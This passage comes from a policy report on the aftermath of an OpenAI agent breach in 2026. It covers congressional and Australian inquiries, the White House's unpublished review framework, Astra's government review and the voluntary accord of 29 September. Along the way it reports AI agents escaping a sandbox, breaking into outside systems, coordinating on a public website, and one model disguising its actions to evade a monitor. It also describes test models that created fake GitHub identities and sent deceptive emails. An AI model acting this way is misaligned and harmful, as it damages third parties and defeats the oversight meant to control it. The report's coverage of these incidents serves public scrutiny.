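OpenAI told the Australian government only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An Australian Senate inquiry then invited the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither agreed to attend on the proposed date. Anthropic asked for another date, according to Stan (2026) in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*. Australian senators would have found it even harder than Hawley to insist that they attend,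 because Australian committees have little power over foreigners who stay abroad.

### What OpenAI knew when Altman was in Washington

It is tempting to line up the dates and conclude that Altman sat in senators' offices on 29 July knowing about all this. The record supports that conclusion for some incidents and leaves it open for others:

| Incident | When it became public | What OpenAI knew on 29 July |
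|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages and internet access, from May | Early August | Some staff had seen both in late May |
| Suspicious ExploitGym run, 27 June | August | Staff had investigated it at the time |
| Accounts that agents accessed in other tests | 28 July | Known, since OpenAI had just mentioned them |
| Unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol in British government tests | 4 August | Not established |
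| Posts on the German website | September | Outside researchers suggest it knew by June |
| Medicare portal, June | September | Not established |
| Two "critical" incidents | 16 October | Not established |

Nobody has published the date OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in. The company may have known for weeks without disclosing it, or it may have found the incident in September while reviewing old records. The delay is bad either way, but Altman would have had something to tell the senators only in the first case.

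The German website matters more because some OpenAI staff may have known that agents were coordinating on this public site before the attack on Hugging Face began. Blumenthal, citing the researchers who found the posts, wrote that OpenAI apparently noticed the activity by June and cut off its agents' access. He asked when OpenAI had found out and why it had not disclosed the activity. OpenAI does not seem to have answered publicly.

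Altman also may not have known everything that others at OpenAI knew. The company has acknowledged that what one team saw in May did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. No published document shows what anyone had told Altman by 29 July about incidents other than the breach.

Senators had some warning that the breach was not a one-off. The newsletter attacksurfaceai pointed out that on 20 July OpenAI had disclosed that it had paused a different internal model for getting round its controls, and that it had once disguised its actions to evade a monitor. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Blumenthal's letter.

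### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI said little in reply to the senators. Its spokesperson Nate Evans told the Associated Press, "We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report," and called the breach an important moment for AI safety. OpenAI defended itself more fully in its August blog post, where it described the breach as a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It also said it had worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of what had happened.

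Much of this defence holds up. OpenAI gave outsiders 1,300 transcripts of its own agents breaking the rules, which a company intent on hiding things would hardly have done. METR thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent", and Hawley took much of the material for his complaint from OpenAI's technical report.

But Hawley was also right that the investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it. METR had said much the same about its own work. His charge of recklessness depends on what the staff on call understood on 27 June, when they let a suspicious test continue, and on who else knew about the agents' earlier behaviour. OpenAI is the only source on both points. CrowdStrike may have checked OpenAI's account, but if so, it has not published the results.

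The internal messages that Hawley demanded would help to settle this, and a court may see them before Congress does. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the breach violated the state's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", Liu reported. If a judge lets the case go ahead, the group can ask for OpenAI's internal records, and the judge can order the company to hand them over without a vote by a congressional committee.

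## What became of the federal review of AI models after 1 August?

The White House finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline, according to one of its officials, but did not publish it. People briefed on it described a voluntary process for closed models nearing release. It excludes open-weight models and would not have applied to the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI put Astra through a government review before releasing it, but neither side has disclosed how long the review took or what officials found. In late September, President Trump rejected new limits on AI and signed a voluntary accord with six companies.

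### Did the agencies meet the deadline?

The AI framework was probably finished on time, at least on paper. An unnamed White House official said on Monday 3 August that it "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but nobody outside the process can check this.

The official was talking about the framework, but the June executive order had also required agencies to build classified tests of hacking ability by the same date. Those tests may not have been ready. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported on 12 August that work on testing standards was continuing. The White House was also still deciding what role CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would play, even though the order had made it one of the three bodies responsible for all of this work.

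The framework may not have been quite final on 4 August, when the administration went through it with companies at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) called the text the companies saw a "current draft".

The order makes the tests classified, but it neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House chose not to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there is no sign that it has been published since. Almost everything known about its contents therefore comes from anonymous people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

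Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Keeping the tests secret makes some sense, but it is much harder to see how publishing the confidentiality rules, or the list of officials a developer should contact, would endanger anyone.

### Which companies agreed to take part?

The government has not published a list. Representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, met the Office of the National Cyber Director on 4 August, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

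Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. This does not mean they have handed over models, and some may never have one that qualifies. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, expected the framework to affect mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part.

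OpenAI is the clearest case of a company that took part in the review. According to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026), the company said in June that it would comply with the order. Altman later confirmed that the government had reviewed Astra.

Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI had already agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Those agreements came before the executive order, so they don't show that the three companies joined the new framework.

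Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the arrangement "soft compliance". In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

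### How the finished process differs from the order

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest description of the finished framework, based on several people briefed on the meetings. It differs from the order in some important ways:

| | June executive order | Finished framework, as described to reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks |
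| Open-weight models | Not excluded | Excluded |
| When to come forward | While a model is still in development | As close to release as possible |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
| Officials involved | The NSA director decides which models qualify | Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review |

The new definition is vaguer than the old one. Axios' sources said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" had a clear meaning. Ramkumar's sources described a narrower test, based on a model's scores on benchmarks of hacking ability, but expected companies and officials to disagree about which models met it. The state of the art also changes, so a model could qualify in August and be unremarkable by December, though no less dangerous.

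The NSA may have kept its role despite the last row of the table. Its director could still decide which models qualify, as the order provides, and leave others to examine them. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work jointly, and 高 reported that the White House had put no single department or official in charge, so a developer with a complaint had nobody obvious to take it to.

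During the review, the models are to stay in high-security environments that keep detailed logs of who uses them. Testing a dangerous model can itself cause harm. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave two models internet access and turned off important safeguards to see how well they could hack. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan also describes a Meta model that broke into another company's systems during a test, after an outside testing firm set up the environment incorrectly.

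### Does it cover tests inside a company?

Like the order, the framework is for models headed to market, so it apparently would not have covered OpenAI's internal research model or the July test.

Officials asked companies for models that were nearly ready, which moved the review further from internal testing. This makes some sense for a small team of reviewers, since results from an early version may not hold for the finished product. But a developer may train and use a model for months before that stage, and OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet during training in May.

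The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, had suggested a remedy in July. It wanted the order to make clear that developers should disclose any system, at any stage of development, that matched the best models on the classified tests. OpenAI would have had to tell the government that the research model existed if it had scored highly enough. An official might then have asked how OpenAI planned to contain its agents, though disclosure alone would not have kept them in the sandbox.

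Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, which may restrict internal use. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, who would have to stop or reduce their use of a model while the government examined it. The word could also refer to government employees, since the order asked for rules on insider risk. Even on Nolan's reading, the restriction would last only a month, at the end of development.

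### Why open-weight models were left out

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption the day after the White House meeting. The exemption may not be permanent, since two people familiar with the meeting told 高 that Trump's advisers had ruled out voluntary testing of open-weight models only for the time being.

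The exemption spares smaller developers some work and lets American companies respond quickly to Chinese open-weight releases. It also excludes the models that worry Washington most, those from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, though these companies were unlikely to join a voluntary American review anyway.

However, the exemption spares American open-weight models a review before release, even though that review is more useful for them than for closed models because nobody can recall published weights. This matters little while open-weight models are worse at hacking than the best closed ones, but Campus Technology warned that the exemption would become harder to defend as they caught up.

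Some of the developers who benefited were uneasy too. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model, and they worried that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Stan complained that the big companies had read the rules but most open-source developers had not.

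### What happened to Astra

The government reviewed Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. In an Axios interview published the same day, Altman confirmed the review and pointed out that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it."

Altman did not say how long the review took. The companies went through the framework at the White House on 4 August, and Altman spoke of the review in the past tense in North Carolina on 2 September. If the review began after the August meeting, it lasted at most 29 days, just within the limit. Officials could have started earlier, since Altman had previewed the model for them in late July, or they could have needed only a week.

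No one has published a result, and the order doesn't provide for a pass or a fail. Only the release itself is certain. OpenAI had delayed Astra over the summer, citing its own safety concerns. There is no public evidence that the government asked for the delay or for changes to the model.

The public evidence about Astra's safety comes mainly from OpenAI. The company's 1 September announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), does not mention the government review, but it gives some idea of the capabilities under review. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In another exercise, it attacked a well-protected browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

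OpenAI also built a test based on the breach, giving models the hardest ExploitGym problems and planting tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of misbehaviour without becoming trustworthy in general. An independent result would have been useful. The government may well have one, but customers and Congress have not seen it.

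### Bessent's regulator and Hassabis's

In July the administration was also considering a more permanent arrangement. Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would vet AI models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal. The plan appealed to companies mainly because a standing body would have procedures they could plan around. They had complained about improvised decisions like the one that took Anthropic's models offline.

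Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, outlined a similar proposal in mid-July and went to Washington to lobby for it. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, has said that under the company's version, the industry would support an independent body, under federal oversight, to verify voluntary safety audits of frontier models. Congress would deal separately with problems such as child safety and copyright by updating existing laws.

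American finance already has a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is private and polices the stockbrokers who pay for it, under the supervision of a federal agency. Such a body can hire specialists more easily than a government department can. But it can also become too close to the companies that fund it, especially when there are only a few of them. The published outline of Bessent's plan doesn't settle the most important question, which is whether the regulator could have blocked a release.

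Opposition to federal vetting came from several directions, though little of it was aimed at Bessent's plan by name:

- David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the president's own strategy for beating China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).
- Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. His complaint was about the framework, but a regulator with real powers would presumably have bothered him more.
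- Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to oversee AI in public view.
- Anthropic wanted mandatory testing and supported giving the government power to block dangerous models, so a body that only checked voluntary audits would not have satisfied it.

Neither proposal had produced a regulator by early December. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in early August, which probably made his campaign harder.

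### "We're looking at controls"

In late July, Trump spoke of controls on AI but did not say what they would be or who would enforce them, and he added that he did not want to restrict developers from building new models. The American Bazaar presented the remark as his response to the breach and took it to mean that the administration might expand its oversight of AI. Both parts of the remark are consistent with the voluntary framework that officials were finishing that week, so he need not have had a tougher plan in mind.

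Trump was clearer on 29 September. At an event to launch a government chatbot, he promised that the United States would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails", a word Altman had used approvingly in July. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," Trump said.

### The White House meeting of 29 September

Later that day Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of the biggest AI companies, members of his Cabinet and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Huang sat at Trump's right and Musk at his left. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories of the resulting accord as Trump, Huang, Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman did not sign. He gave a television interview that day about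 OpenAI's growing focus on safety.

According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has four points. Each company is to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent outside auditor to judge whether they work, and have a board committee consider the auditor's reports. The signatories left open the possibility of turning these steps into law "over time".

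Unlike the review framework, internal controls would at least apply before a model is ready for release. If OpenAI's board had received an outside auditor's report in June, someone senior might have learned that agents were using the package service to communicate. But several of the companies already had some of these controls in place. An outside auditor also reports to the company that hired it, and the board can fail to act on a bad report.

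Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally binding. He also compared it to a constitution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Amodei was less enthusiastic and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Outside experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the country should rely so much on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

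### Johnson's position on legislation

Johnson did not commit to any legislation. After the lunch he said that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and would continue to assess and deliberate, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He spent more time praising the companies' principles than describing a law he might support. As Speaker, he largely controlled what reached the House floor, so his position hurt the chances of the two House bills that followed the breach.

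Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate that day to pass a new, shorter bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards, and would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.

Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He also wanted Congress to deal with the growing number of state AI laws. He said he was working with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a different bill about catastrophic risks.

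### The rules in force in early December 2026

Trump created a new body to coordinate AI policy, but it isn't a regulator. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead what he calls the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

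Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no authority under any statute. Three of its four leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick, who had led the work on the review framework, are not among the four.

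*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the task force has to reconcile Cabinet factions sharply divided over AI. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). There is no sign that it has since replaced the framework or made it compulsory.

A developer preparing to release a frontier model in early December therefore faced these federal rules:

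- *Review before release.* The developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to a closed model. It could also decline, and for an open-weight model the framework did not ask for a review at all.
- *Audits.* The six companies that signed the September accord had promised to hire outside auditors. The accord itself set no legal penalty for breaking that promise, although the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and might try to use that power against one that misrepresented its audits.
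- *Export controls.* The Commerce Department had lifted its controls on Anthropic's models but kept the power to impose new ones on any developer.
- *Tests inside the company.* No federal AI law required a developer to get permission for a test like OpenAI's in July, to let anyone inspect the sandbox, or to report an escape. Some states, including California, had their own laws on frontier models.
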